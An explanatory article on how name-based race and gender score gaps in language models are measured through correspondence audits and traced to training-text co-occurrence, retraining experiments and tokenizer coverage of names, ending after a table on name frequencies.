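# Name-based gender and race gaps in language models: causes in training and artefacts of the prompt

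## What a name-based score gap is and how it is measured

A name-based score gap is the average difference in a language model's output between names associated with two groups, when everything else in the input stays the same. The output may be a rating of a job applicant, a yes or no on a loan, a suggested salary or a place in a ranking. Language models are programs that produce text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and companies have begun to use them in decisions about people. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a legal challenge to automated screening more generally. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

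The method for measuring these gaps is older than the models. Social scientists developed it to detect discrimination by human employers.

### How a name can reach a score

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. The usual algorithm builds its list of tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000, based on how often each chunk of text appears (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). A common first name may therefore be one token and a rare name several.

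Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts the next token at each position. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The text needs no labels, and nobody marks which of its patterns are fair or relevant to hiring. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

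The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main post-training techniques: supervised fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, often based on human feedback. A gap in the finished assistant can come from either stage, or from the two having conflicting effects.

Given a prompt, the text a user supplies, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is; at zero, the most probable token is always picked. If a user asks whether to interview a candidate, changing the name on the résumé can slightly shift the probabilities of "yes" and "no". At temperature zero, that shift changes the answer only if the two probabilities were already nearly equal. A name change can therefore affect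 the probabilities for every résumé and still leave most of the answers the same.

### The correspondence audit

In ordinary employment data, a Black and a White worker who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer, who has more information about them. In a correspondence audit, the researcher avoids this problem by submitting fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and counting the replies.

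The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each advertisement usually received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with one résumé of each strength given a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White one. They chose the names by comparing frequencies by race in Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asking people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. Maurice and Jerome failed this second check because many respondents did not identify them as African-American names, although they were distinctively so in the birth records.

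Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for résumés with African-American names. The gap is 3.20 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. Bertrand and Mullainathan calculate that it equals the benefit of about eight more years of experience. Most employers showed no difference, chiefly because 83% of the advertisements led to no callbacks. Employers favoured the White applicants for about 8.4% of advertisements and the African-American applicants for 3.5%, and the average gap is the net result.

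Bertrand and Mullainathan also describe the method's weakness, which audits of models share. A name on a résumé only suggests race. Some employers may not notice the name or may not associate it with the intended race, and people with distinctive names do not represent everyone in their racial group.

The largest modern version comes from Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to eight applications per job, sent in pairs with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. They used about 500 full names for each combination of race and gender, so a few odd names are unlikely to drive the result. Within each combination, they detected no difference in contact rates between first names, which they take as a sign that employers were reacting mainly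 to the race and gender the names conveyed.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. The main estimate of the gap is 2.1 points, from a regression that controls for other résumé traits, the region and the wave of the experiment.

Gao and colleagues report a smaller gap of 1.6 points for the same experiment after conditioning on employer and occupation, which means comparing applications to the same employer for the same kind of work. But in Kline and colleagues' own tables, the mean gap is 1.96 points when effects for firms and job titles are fitted together. The tables do include a difference of 1.6, from a regression that lets each of the other traits have its own effect for White and for Black names. That figure describes one reference type of applicant (a man under 40 with no associate degree and no clubs or pronouns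 listed), not the average applicant. So 2.1 is the human baseline to use. Gao and colleagues present a gap of 2.12 points in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2023, as larger than the human gap, when it is practically the same size.

The gap of 2.1 points in this experiment is only 9% of the contact rate for Black names, against 50% in the earlier study, largely because these employers contacted far more applicants overall. Audits of models can therefore give quite different impressions of the same behaviour depending on whether they report gaps in points or in per cent. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured men and others women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between companies, so an audit that reports only the average can miss a good deal of unequal treatment.

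### The same experiment on a model

Testing a model instead of an employer makes the experiment cheaper and, in one respect, better controlled. A human recruiter who received the same résumé twice under different names would notice, but a model that handles each request separately has no memory of the previous one. A researcher can therefore put both names on the same profile and compare the answers.

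To do this at scale, researchers write a template, the fixed wording into which they insert names and profiles. In their template, Gao and colleagues tell the model to act as a hiring manager, give it a real job posting and an invented candidate, and require a one-word answer, yes or no. Model audits are somewhat less comparable to field experiments in this respect, because the researcher's instructions partly determine how the model decides, whereas real employers follow their own procedures.

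The gap itself is simple arithmetic. Let s(i, A) be the score of profile i under a name from group A, and s(i, B) the score of the same profile under a name from group B. Over n profiles:

gap = (1/n) × the sum over all profiles of [s(i, A) − s(i, B)]

This equals the mean score for group A names minus the mean score for group B names. A positive gap favours group A. If the output is yes or no, a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the gap becomes a difference between two callback rates. Take four profiles scored from 0 to 100, with invented numbers:

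| Profile | Score with a group A name | Score with a group B name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| 2 | 65 | 66 | −1 |
| 3 | 81 | 78 | +3 |
| 4 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Mean | 69 | 68 | +1 |

The gap is +1 point. If the group B name on profile 3 had been different and the model had scored that version 84, the difference on that profile would be −3 and the gap across all four profiles would be −0.5. Because changing one name can reverse the sign of the gap, serious audits use many names and many profiles.

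The measured gap also depends on whether the model gives a score or a decision. If every profile in the table that scores 60 or more gets an interview, profiles 1, 2 and 3 pass under either name and profile 4 fails under either, so the gap in interview rates is zero. If the threshold rises to 71 and the scores stay the same, two of the four profiles pass with group A names but only one passes with group B names, a gap of 25 percentage points. An audit that records only decisions can therefore miss a small, steady difference in scores or make it look much larger, depending on the threshold.

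The same request can also return different answers when repeated. Setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this noise, as *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cautions about its own runs.

### Why the same kind of audit gives opposite answers

Audits of language models disagree on whether there is a gap and on its direction. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) describes an early audit by Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko, in which GPT-4 suggested offering half as much for a used bicycle when the seller had a Black-sounding name. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured White names, while thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models on hiring, lending and medical triage,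 and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. On gender, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports higher salary estimates for the male version of a résumé in every combination of model and recruiter role tested, although the male and female versions differed in pronouns and descriptive wording as well as in the name.

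These studies used different models, names, profiles, questions and outputs, so comparing their results cannot show which of those choices explains the disagreement. It helps to consider the three possible sources of each gap.

The test itself may produce a score gap. Suppose a researcher shows the model two candidates at a time and always lists the group A name first. If the model tends to prefer the first candidate, group A will score higher even if the names have no effect. The same happens if the researcher assigns group A names, by accident or bad design, to the stronger profiles. Such a gap is an artefact of the experiment. It may reflect how the model handles lists, but it isn't evidence that the model responds to race or gender.

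The model may also have responded to something about the name other than race or gender. A rare name breaks into more tokens than a common one, and Keita and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that a name can also convey education, income and citizenship. If the Black names in an audit are rarer than the White names, rarity is a confound, meaning that it varies with race across the chosen names and may explain the measured gap. Comparing rare and common names within one racial group would help show whether it does. A penalty for rare names would still affect Black applicants more if they have such names more often. Similarly, Kline and colleagues point out that the US federal employment regulator pursues both unequal treatment based on protected traits and practices that target some other characteristic but fall harder on a protected group.

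The remaining possibility is that the model responded to the race or gender that the name conveyed. The evidence for this is stronger when the shift appears across many names of a group, persists after the researcher has matched the names for rarity and social class, and does not depend on the order of the candidates. This explanation does not assume that the model has a motive. An audit looks for a decision effect, which means that the score, choice or recommendation changes because the name changed. An association between a name and an attribute is not enough, because a model may express that link when asked and still score two résumés alike.

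These sources can combine in a single measured gap and offset each other. If being listed first adds 3 points and the model scores group A 2 points lower because of the names, an audit that always lists group A first will find a gap of +1 in favour of the group the model disadvantages. An audit that always lists group A second will find a gap of −5. Only the average of the two orders, −2, isolates the response to the names.

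But a gap that appears under some prompts and not others is an artefact only if the condition that produces it exists only in the experiment. A model might give two equal candidates the same score when it rates them one at a time, but favour one group when the prompt forbids a tie. The second result matters little to an employer whose system rates applicants singly, but it describes what applicants will face if the system must return one name per vacancy. A finding of no gap can also depend on the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests, so a model that passes under one format has not been shown to pass under others that a company may use.

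How much a prompt-dependent gap matters in practice therefore depends on how many real decisions use prompts like the one that produced it. A model might show a gap of 3 points under one template and none under the others. If a company uses that template for 80% of its applications, and the applicants are otherwise similar, its overall gap is 2.4 points, slightly more than the human gap in the large American experiment. If it uses the template for 1%, the overall gap is 0.03 points, but the applicants in that 1% still face a 3-point gap.

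## How training text attaches social associations to names

In pretraining, a model learns to link a name to the words that tend to appear near it, because using the name makes those words easier to predict. Next-token prediction is enough to create these links, without anyone giving the model a list of women's names or of names common among Black Americans.

### From co-occurrence to association

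When a language model is trained on the sentence "Emily works as a nurse", it first converts each word, treated here as one token for simplicity, into a vector, a list of numbers that training can change. The model's layers then combine the vectors of the words so far, so the calculation at the word "a" carries information from "Emily". The model uses this calculation to give a probability to the next word, "nurse". The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, so it is larger when "nurse" was less probable. An algorithm then works back through the calculation and slightly changes every number that contributed to it, including those in the vector for "Emily", to make "nurse" more probable.

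A single training sentence has almost no effect on a model's predictions, but over a whole corpus, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "nurse" follows "Emily" more often than it follows "Greg" in otherwise similar sentences, a model can lower its loss by making "nurse" more probable after "Emily". This is true whether the pattern reflects who actually works as a nurse or only which web pages happened to enter the corpus.

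A common measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(x, y) = log2 [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 windows, or short stretches of text. "Emily" and "Greg" each appear in 2,000 of them, and "nurse" appears in 1,000. If the words occurred independently, each name would appear with "nurse" in 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.001 = 2 windows.

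| Name | Windows shared with "nurse" | Expected if independent | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Greg | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |

A model can lower its loss by learning these associations. "Nurse" appears in 0.1% of all windows but in 0.4% of the windows with "Emily". A model that ignores the name and predicts 0.1% has a loss of about 10 bits on "nurse", while one that predicts 0.4% has a loss of about 8. The 2-bit difference is the PMI, though the second model has a very slightly larger loss on every other word. After "Greg", the best prediction falls to 0.05%, so "nurse" is eight times as likely after "Emily" as after "Greg", although it is unlikely after either.

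PMI can change sharply when counts are small. In the example, one more window containing both "Greg" and "nurse" would raise their PMI from −1 to 0. A window count also does not distinguish "Emily is a nurse" from "Emily thanked the nurse". A language model can use grammar to tell these apart, so PMI is only a rough guide to what it learns.

A name can acquire an association with a word that never appears near it. If two names occur in similar contexts, such as near "she" and "her", training pushes their vectors in similar directions, and part of what the model learns about one carries over to the other. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) describe the same effect for ordinary words and call it indirect bias. For example, "football" and "business" may become linked because both appear with masculine words.

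### Early tests on word vectors

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan introduced one of the first widely used tests of such associations, the Word Embedding Association Test. It predates today's language models and works on a fixed table of one vector per word. The test gives each name a score: the average similarity between its vector and those of one set of words, such as "career" and "salary", minus the average similarity to another set, such as "home" and "children". It then divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation across all the names. The result, d, is zero if the groups have the same average score.

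Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran the career and family version with eight male names, including John and Paul, and eight female names, including Amy and Joan. The male names were closer to the career words. The effect was very large in both sets of vectors, with d = 1.74 for those trained on news text and d = 1.88 for those trained on Wikipedia.

A racial version of the test compares names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and researchers still apply its lists to language models. *RPAM* (2026) reprints two sets of names. The larger has 32 names associated with European Americans and 32 with African Americans, including Jerome, which failed Bertrand and Mullainathan's recognition check. The smaller has 16 names per group, including Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal from the title of their paper. The unpleasant words used with the larger set include "jail", "prison" and "poverty", and the pleasant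 words include "diploma". A name could therefore score as unpleasant because the corpus contains many crime reports about people who have it, even if no sentence is hostile towards them.

These tests use a fixed vector for each word, whereas a language model computes a word's vector from its context. The test results also may not predict how a system behaves when it performs a task.

### When the associations appear

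In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the timing. They tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. The main series came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers also publish the training text. The OLMo 2 models have 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and their checkpoints cover pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

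The team used two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs). In one pair, Italy is "known for being full of" either "lazy" or "diligent" people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability per byte to the stereotyped sentence. A score of 50% means no overall preference. The team also tried multiple-choice questions, but the smaller models strongly preferred particular answer letters, which can push a bias score towards zero whatever the model has learned.

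In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 training steps, about 6.8% of pretraining. Scores then stayed roughly level through the later stages, with small shifts for some types of bias. In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the score was 46.1% before training, 54.0% after 5,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000. For the pairs on race, it rose from 53.0% to 57.1% over the same 20,000 steps.

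The untrained model had learned nothing about any group, yet it scored 46.1% overall and only 20.7% on religion. These differences from 50% must come from the form of the sentences, such as their length or the tokens they contain, so they are artefacts in the sense used here. After 20,000 training steps, the model's preference for stereotypes about religion had doubled to 41.4%, although that score alone would suggest a preference against them. The change from the untrained model is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%.

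Bias scores also rose with general language ability. Across checkpoints of OLMo 2, the correlation between the overall bias score and success at predicting the last word of a passage was between 0.80 and 0.96, depending on the benchmark and the checkpoints included. This is weak evidence of a common cause, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

A comparison with the training text gets closer to the mechanism. For each sentence pair, Yahia and colleagues calculated:

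ΔPMI = PMI(group word, stereotyped term) − PMI(group word, opposite term)

For the Italian example, this shows whether "Italy" is more closely tied to "lazy" than to "diligent" in the corpus. They counted a joint appearance when the second word occurred within 40 words of the first, and they added 1 to each count so that a zero would not break the formula. (In the nurse example, this adjustment would change the PMI from 2 to about 2.2 for Emily and from −1 to about 0 for Greg, so it can hide a negative association when counts are small.)

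They then tested whether the model preferred the stereotype more strongly in pairs with a higher ΔPMI. They used a partial correlation because common words get higher probabilities in general, which could make a simple correlation misleading. They ranked the pairs on every measure, used regressions to remove what four controls could explain, and correlated what remained. The controls were the frequency of the words the two sentences share, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in length.

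At the start of training, co-occurrence in the text and the models' preferences were not correlated. From step 2,000 onward the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both model families and on both benchmarks. It rose sharply early in pretraining, then stayed fairly stable, and post-training largely preserved it. It also appeared in most types of bias when each was considered separately. The result fits the next-word prediction account well, but statistical significance does not show that the link is strong. Some other property of the text could also produce both the co-occurrence and the preference. The benchmarks concern groups and occupations in general, so neither isolates the effect of a first name.

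### How much depends on chance and on the choice of text

If the text determines the associations, models trained on the same text should have similar associations. Yahia and colleagues tested this with ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters each, identical except for the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. They also compared 25 models of 1 billion parameters each, trained on different data recipes (selections and mixtures of text). The table shows the scores on race.

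| Comparison | CrowS-Pairs, race: range (mean) | StereoSet, race: range (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, same text | 45.3–52.0% (48.8%) | 51.9–56.1% (54.0%) |
| 25 data recipes | 50.8–59.1% (55.4%) | 54.5–61.8% (58.2%) |

Changing only the random seed moved the race score on CrowS-Pairs by 6.7 points. The ten models trained on the same text leaned slightly against the stereotype on one benchmark and towards it on the other. The seed made less difference for all types of bias combined, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 points. The largest swing for any named type of bias was 19.4 points, for physical appearance, but that amounts to 14 sentence pairs out of 72. An audit of one finished model may therefore partly reflect chance in its training run.

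The recipes had some effect on the scores, but it followed no simple rule. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Blending two corpora gave StereoSet scores of 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9% as the share of the second rose from zero to 100% in equal steps. The paper describes this pattern as non-monotonic, but each score has a margin of error of about two points, so it could be noise.

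Filtering for educational content made a clearer difference. When developers kept only the top 3% of a web corpus, as ranked by a classifier, the overall CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%, well outside the margins of error. The StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, which was within the margins of error. Text selection can therefore change an association score, but the measured effect may be large or negligible depending on the test.

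### Where the preference sits in the model

A correlation with the corpus does not show that the model uses the group word when it prefers a stereotype. Yahia and colleagues tested whether it does with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another.

The procedure has three runs. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence about Italy as usual. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the vector for "Italy", which disrupts the information about the group. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore the original internal values at one word and one layer. If the preference for "lazy" returns, those values help cause it. With LPD as the average difference in log probability between the stereotyped and the opposite sentence, the share recovered is:

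(LPD patched − LPD corrupted) / (LPD clean − LPD corrupted)

A result of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. For race, restoring the values for the group word at the first layer recovered 45% to 70% of what the noise had removed, depending on the model. The group word therefore helps cause the preference.

The same data also show that this contribution is limited. In OLMo 2 before post-training, the average preference on race was 0.130. Scrambling the group word with noise reduced it by 0.070, leaving 0.060, almost half of the apparent stereotype. Perhaps the noise left some information intact, or the stereotyped ending was the more probable wording whatever group the sentence described. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the noise removed 0.095 of 0.112. Two models with similar scores can therefore depend on the group word to very different degrees.

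The researchers also compared models before and after post-training by patching values from the base model into the finished assistant, and the reverse. At the group word in the first layer, the recovered share differed by at most 0.024 from patching within a single model. The preference on race fell by 2% to 4% after post-training in the three model families tested, but none of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

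Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Their measurements don't establish this, because a model's answers as an assistant can change even when its sentence probabilities stay the same. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia and Hoyle, 2026) found that every post-training stage of OLMo 3 raised the odds that the model would make a character of unspecified gender female in open-ended stories.

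### From a corpus to generated text

In an older study, *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues traced gender associations from a corpus into whole passages of text. They used the first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters, and Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus that supplied its training text. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, 84.8%.

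They then prompted the models with openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". With 23 prompts, four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, they collected more than three million texts from the base model and two post-trained versions. The share of women in the base model's texts correlated strongly with their share in Dolma across prompts and settings.

The base model also exaggerated the imbalance. The gender split for an occupation was on average 25 percentage points from even in Dolma (equivalent to 75 to 25) and 35 points from even in the base model's output. The two figures are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers counted words within sentences for the corpus but classified whole responses for the model, discarding any that mentioned both genders. The post-trained versions included many more women in their responses, though they also received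 differently worded prompts.

This study is also correlational. Dolma resembles the rest of the web, and both resemble the labour market, so the correlation alone cannot show that particular sentences produced particular outputs. Testing that requires changing the sentences in the training text.

### Changing the text and retraining

In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the basic method, counterfactual data augmentation. For each training sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the word swapped. For example, "he" became "she" and "actor" became "actress". In the enlarged corpus, an occupation appears about equally often with each gender, so gender no longer helps to predict it.

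Lu and colleagues tested the method on a system that works out which person a pronoun refers to. Its gender bias on occupations fell by 66%, and its accuracy rose from 67.2 to 67.4. They also found that bias grew as the loss fell during training on the original text. The models were small by present standards, but this is what one would expect if the associations help with prediction.

Two experiments applied the idea to pretraining larger models. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues, the developers of Pythia, swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining and measured the effect on gender bias. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) extended this to OLMo 2 with a more targeted design.

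In one experiment, researchers started from sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two professions, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". They selected the pairs that a checkpoint answered correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrongly when it did not. They then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender in the training documents that mentioned those professions. Finally, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and repeated that stretch of training with the edited documents, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the text.

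The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences fell in both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model, for both mostly male and mostly female professions. The researchers had picked items on which the model was already biased, and such items tend to look less extreme when tested again. But they compared the edited run with a fresh run on the original text, which corrects for this, and they repeated each run three times. This is good evidence that pronouns near a profession help cause the bias. It is less clear how long the change lasts, because the edited stretches were only 500 and 150 steps long, and later training on unedited text could restore the association.

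A companion experiment on facts suggests that direct co-occurrence is only part of the mechanism. Nadkarni and colleagues removed documents in which pairs such as "Paris" and "France" appeared together, just before the model would have learned the fact that connects them. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped only when they removed documents that mentioned either term. The model must have learned the rest from earlier text or indirect links. If models learn associations with names the way they learn facts, removing every sentence that joins a name to a stereotype would weaken the association without eliminating it.

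### Experiments on names

Lu and colleagues' method left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, to avoid sentences about a male Queen Elizabeth. Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that this could strengthen a stereotype. In a passage about Tom, a powerful executive, "he" stays in both the original and the copy, so the corpus now links "he" with "executive" twice.

Their solution was to swap the names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and paired each male name with a female one. Pairing by frequency alone could match John with Taylor, a name that many men also have. Pairing only by how strongly a name signals gender could match the very common James with the rare Sybil, which would then appear in the contexts where James had been. The researchers therefore matched on both properties. They made the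 swaps in each document with a probability of one half, replacing the original text instead of adding a swapped copy.

After the intervention, the words that had been most biased clustered much less by gender, with cluster purity falling by 58% for news text and 39% for Wikipedia. Two of the association tests for news text represent gender with words such as "he" and "sister". On these, the effect size (d) fell from 1.32 to −0.19 for the link between gender and mathematics, and from 1.50 to 0.48 for the link with science. On the career and family test, which uses first names, d fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 and remained highly significant. The intervention was designed for names, but it had the least effect on the only one of these tests that used them. A classifier could also still recover the former gender leaning of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia vectors.

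In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, instead of word vectors. They gave it templates such as "[PERSON] studied [BLANK] at college", inserted names that belong to one gender at least 80% of the time, and recorded the model's three most probable completions. They then calculated the average number of completions per template that differed significantly between male and female names. When they grouped names at random, the average was 0.0 or 0.1, so larger values reflect gender.

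Swapping only words such as "man" and "woman" in the pretraining text broke the link between gender words and their contexts but left the associations of first names almost intact. The measure for gendered nouns fell from 1.0 to 0.1, while the measure for names fell only from 3.4 to 3.1.

They then directly swapped only names starting with A to M and tested whether the effect reached names starting with N to Z. They tried three kinds of replacement: a name of the same gender, the opposite gender, or a randomly chosen gender.

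| Names tested | No swapping | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to M (swapped in training) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| N to Z (left alone) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Random replacement reduced the measure by 69% for the treated names and by 20% for the untreated ones. Webster and colleagues infer that the intervention weakened a general concept of gender as well as the associations of individual names. The fall from 2.5 to 2.0 for untreated names is consistent with that, but it is small, and the figures have no error ranges.

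The same-gender column works as a placebo, because replacing one woman's name with another's does not change how gender relates to context. Yet this replacement accounts for 1.4 of the 2.7 points that random replacement removed from the treated names. Extra training is an unlikely explanation, because the untreated names did not improve. It seems more likely that part of each association was specific to the name, perhaps because of a few well-known people with that name, and that mixing the names diluted it. An auditor who used only a handful of names could mistake these associations for a gender effect.

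The benefits also depended on the model. In ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, swapping gendered words raised the measure for names from 3.1 to 3.7.

### The missing experiment on racially associated names

All the retraining results so far concern gender, which is unusually easy to edit in text because English marks it in pronouns and most gendered words have an obvious counterpart. In 2019, Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested that name swapping could also address racial bias, but they knew of no one who had tried it and warned that suitable pairs might be hard to find.

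Two later projects came closer. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on text in which a program had rewritten demographic words. On a template test where lower scores mean weaker associations, the gender score of the smaller-corpus version fell from 36.1 to 19.9, but the race score fell only from 27.3 to 23.8. With ten times as much text, the race score fell only from 28.4 to 27.6. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is an even balance, the race score stayed at 55.0 with the smaller corpus and rose from 53.9 to 57.6 with the larger one.

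*Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) includes a side experiment that replaced names and other mentions of one racial group with those of another in the training text for distilled models, which are small models that learn to imitate a larger one. The researchers measured whether the resulting models wrote positively or negatively about each of four groups. They did not test decisions such as choosing an applicant or approving a loan. They replaced first and last names independently, which could create mismatched combinations.

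None of these experiments changes racially associated names in a pretraining corpus and then measures the model's decisions, and no published study appears to have done so. The claim that training text causes racial gaps in hiring or lending scores therefore rests on two partial findings: text causes some gender associations, and models' preferences on race correlate with co-occurrence in their corpora. The inference is reasonable, but it still needs direct evidence that such associations affect decisions.

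Researchers could run the study by pairing distinctively Black and White names of similar frequency, swapping them in half of the documents, and retraining an open model from a saved checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with pronouns. A second model, retrained on text with names swapped only within each racial group, would serve as the placebo. Both models would go through the same post-training and correspondence audit. If the racial gap shrank only in the model trained on swaps between groups, the contexts in which the names appear would be a cause of the gap.

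Even that result would be somewhat ambiguous, because swapping a first name leaves the surname, neighbourhood and relatives in the document unchanged, and these would preserve some of the original signal. A name's contexts also include its bearers' occupations and income, so the experiment could not separate race from social class unless the researchers also matched the names on class.

Cost is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than before. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes testing such edits on a very small training corpus to reduce the expense, and reports that models can acquire biases similar to BERT's from it. The corpus covers broadly the same topics as BERT's but mentions Black and Muslim people much less. Before using it to test edits involving racially associated names, researchers would need to check that the names appear often enough for a model to learn anything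 about them.

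## How a name's rarity and spelling affect the model

A gap can also arise without any stereotype in the training text if one group's names appear there less often than another's. The model has fewer examples of a rare name to learn from, and its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is more likely to split the name into several tokens.

### One token or several

Many tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair as a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developers chose.

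*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of Emily and Emilee. A tokenizer may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into two, "Emi" and "lee", so the model looks up one vector for Emily and two for Emilee. Suppose the training text contains "Emily" 100,000 times and "Emilee" 500 times. All 100,000 occurrences of "Emily" adjust its vector. The vectors for "Emi" and "lee" change with every word that contains those pieces, but only 500 occurrences train the later layers on the combination.

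Rarity and splitting usually go together, but they affect the model differently. Rarity limits how much the model can learn about a name, while splitting makes it process the name as several tokens instead of one. Neither necessarily lowers a name's score. The model might not apply a stereotype to a rare name, because the name appears in too few training sentences for the model to learn the association.

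### Which names get their own token

Nayeem and Rafiei checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Some of the models share a tokenizer, so the 12 produce eight distinct patterns. Of these names, 23,095 (fewer than 5%) were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all of them. The number per model ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 20,020 for Aya. A name counted if any of eight variants, with different capitals and with or without a space in front, was a single token, so a name such as Grace can count because it is also an ordinary word.

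To compare groups, they kept 7,469 names with at least 100 bearers, at least 70% of them in one racial group and 70% of one gender. Among these, 47.2% of White names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 46.4% of Asian names and 17.6% of Black names. The share was highest for White men's names (64.8%) and lowest for Black women's (12.1%). A regression then adjusted for the number of people with each name and for its length:

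| Comparison | Odds ratio for a single token | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black vs White names | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Hispanic vs White names | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander vs White names | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 |
| Male vs female names | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 |
| Number of bearers (log), one standard deviation higher | 2.94 | 2.74–3.15 |
| Length, one standard deviation higher | 0.51 | 0.48–0.55 |

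An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a White name has a 50% chance of being a single token, a Black name with the same number of bearers and letters has about a 30% chance.

The remaining racial difference most likely arises because Black and Hispanic names appear in text less often than the number of people who have them would suggest. The regression uses the number of voters with each name, whereas a tokenizer's vocabulary depends on how often a string appears in text. The difference therefore does not mean that tokenizers respond to race.

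An older study, *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021), supports this. It counted how often each of 3,757 first names appears in the training text of four early language models, or in reconstructions of that text. The table gives the median count on Wikipedia, which supplied much of BERT's training text, and the share of names that BERT's tokenizer keeps as a single token.

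| Names | Median count on Wikipedia | One token in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White male | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black male | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian male | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic male | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White female | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian female | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic female | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black female | 1,566 | 8.1% |

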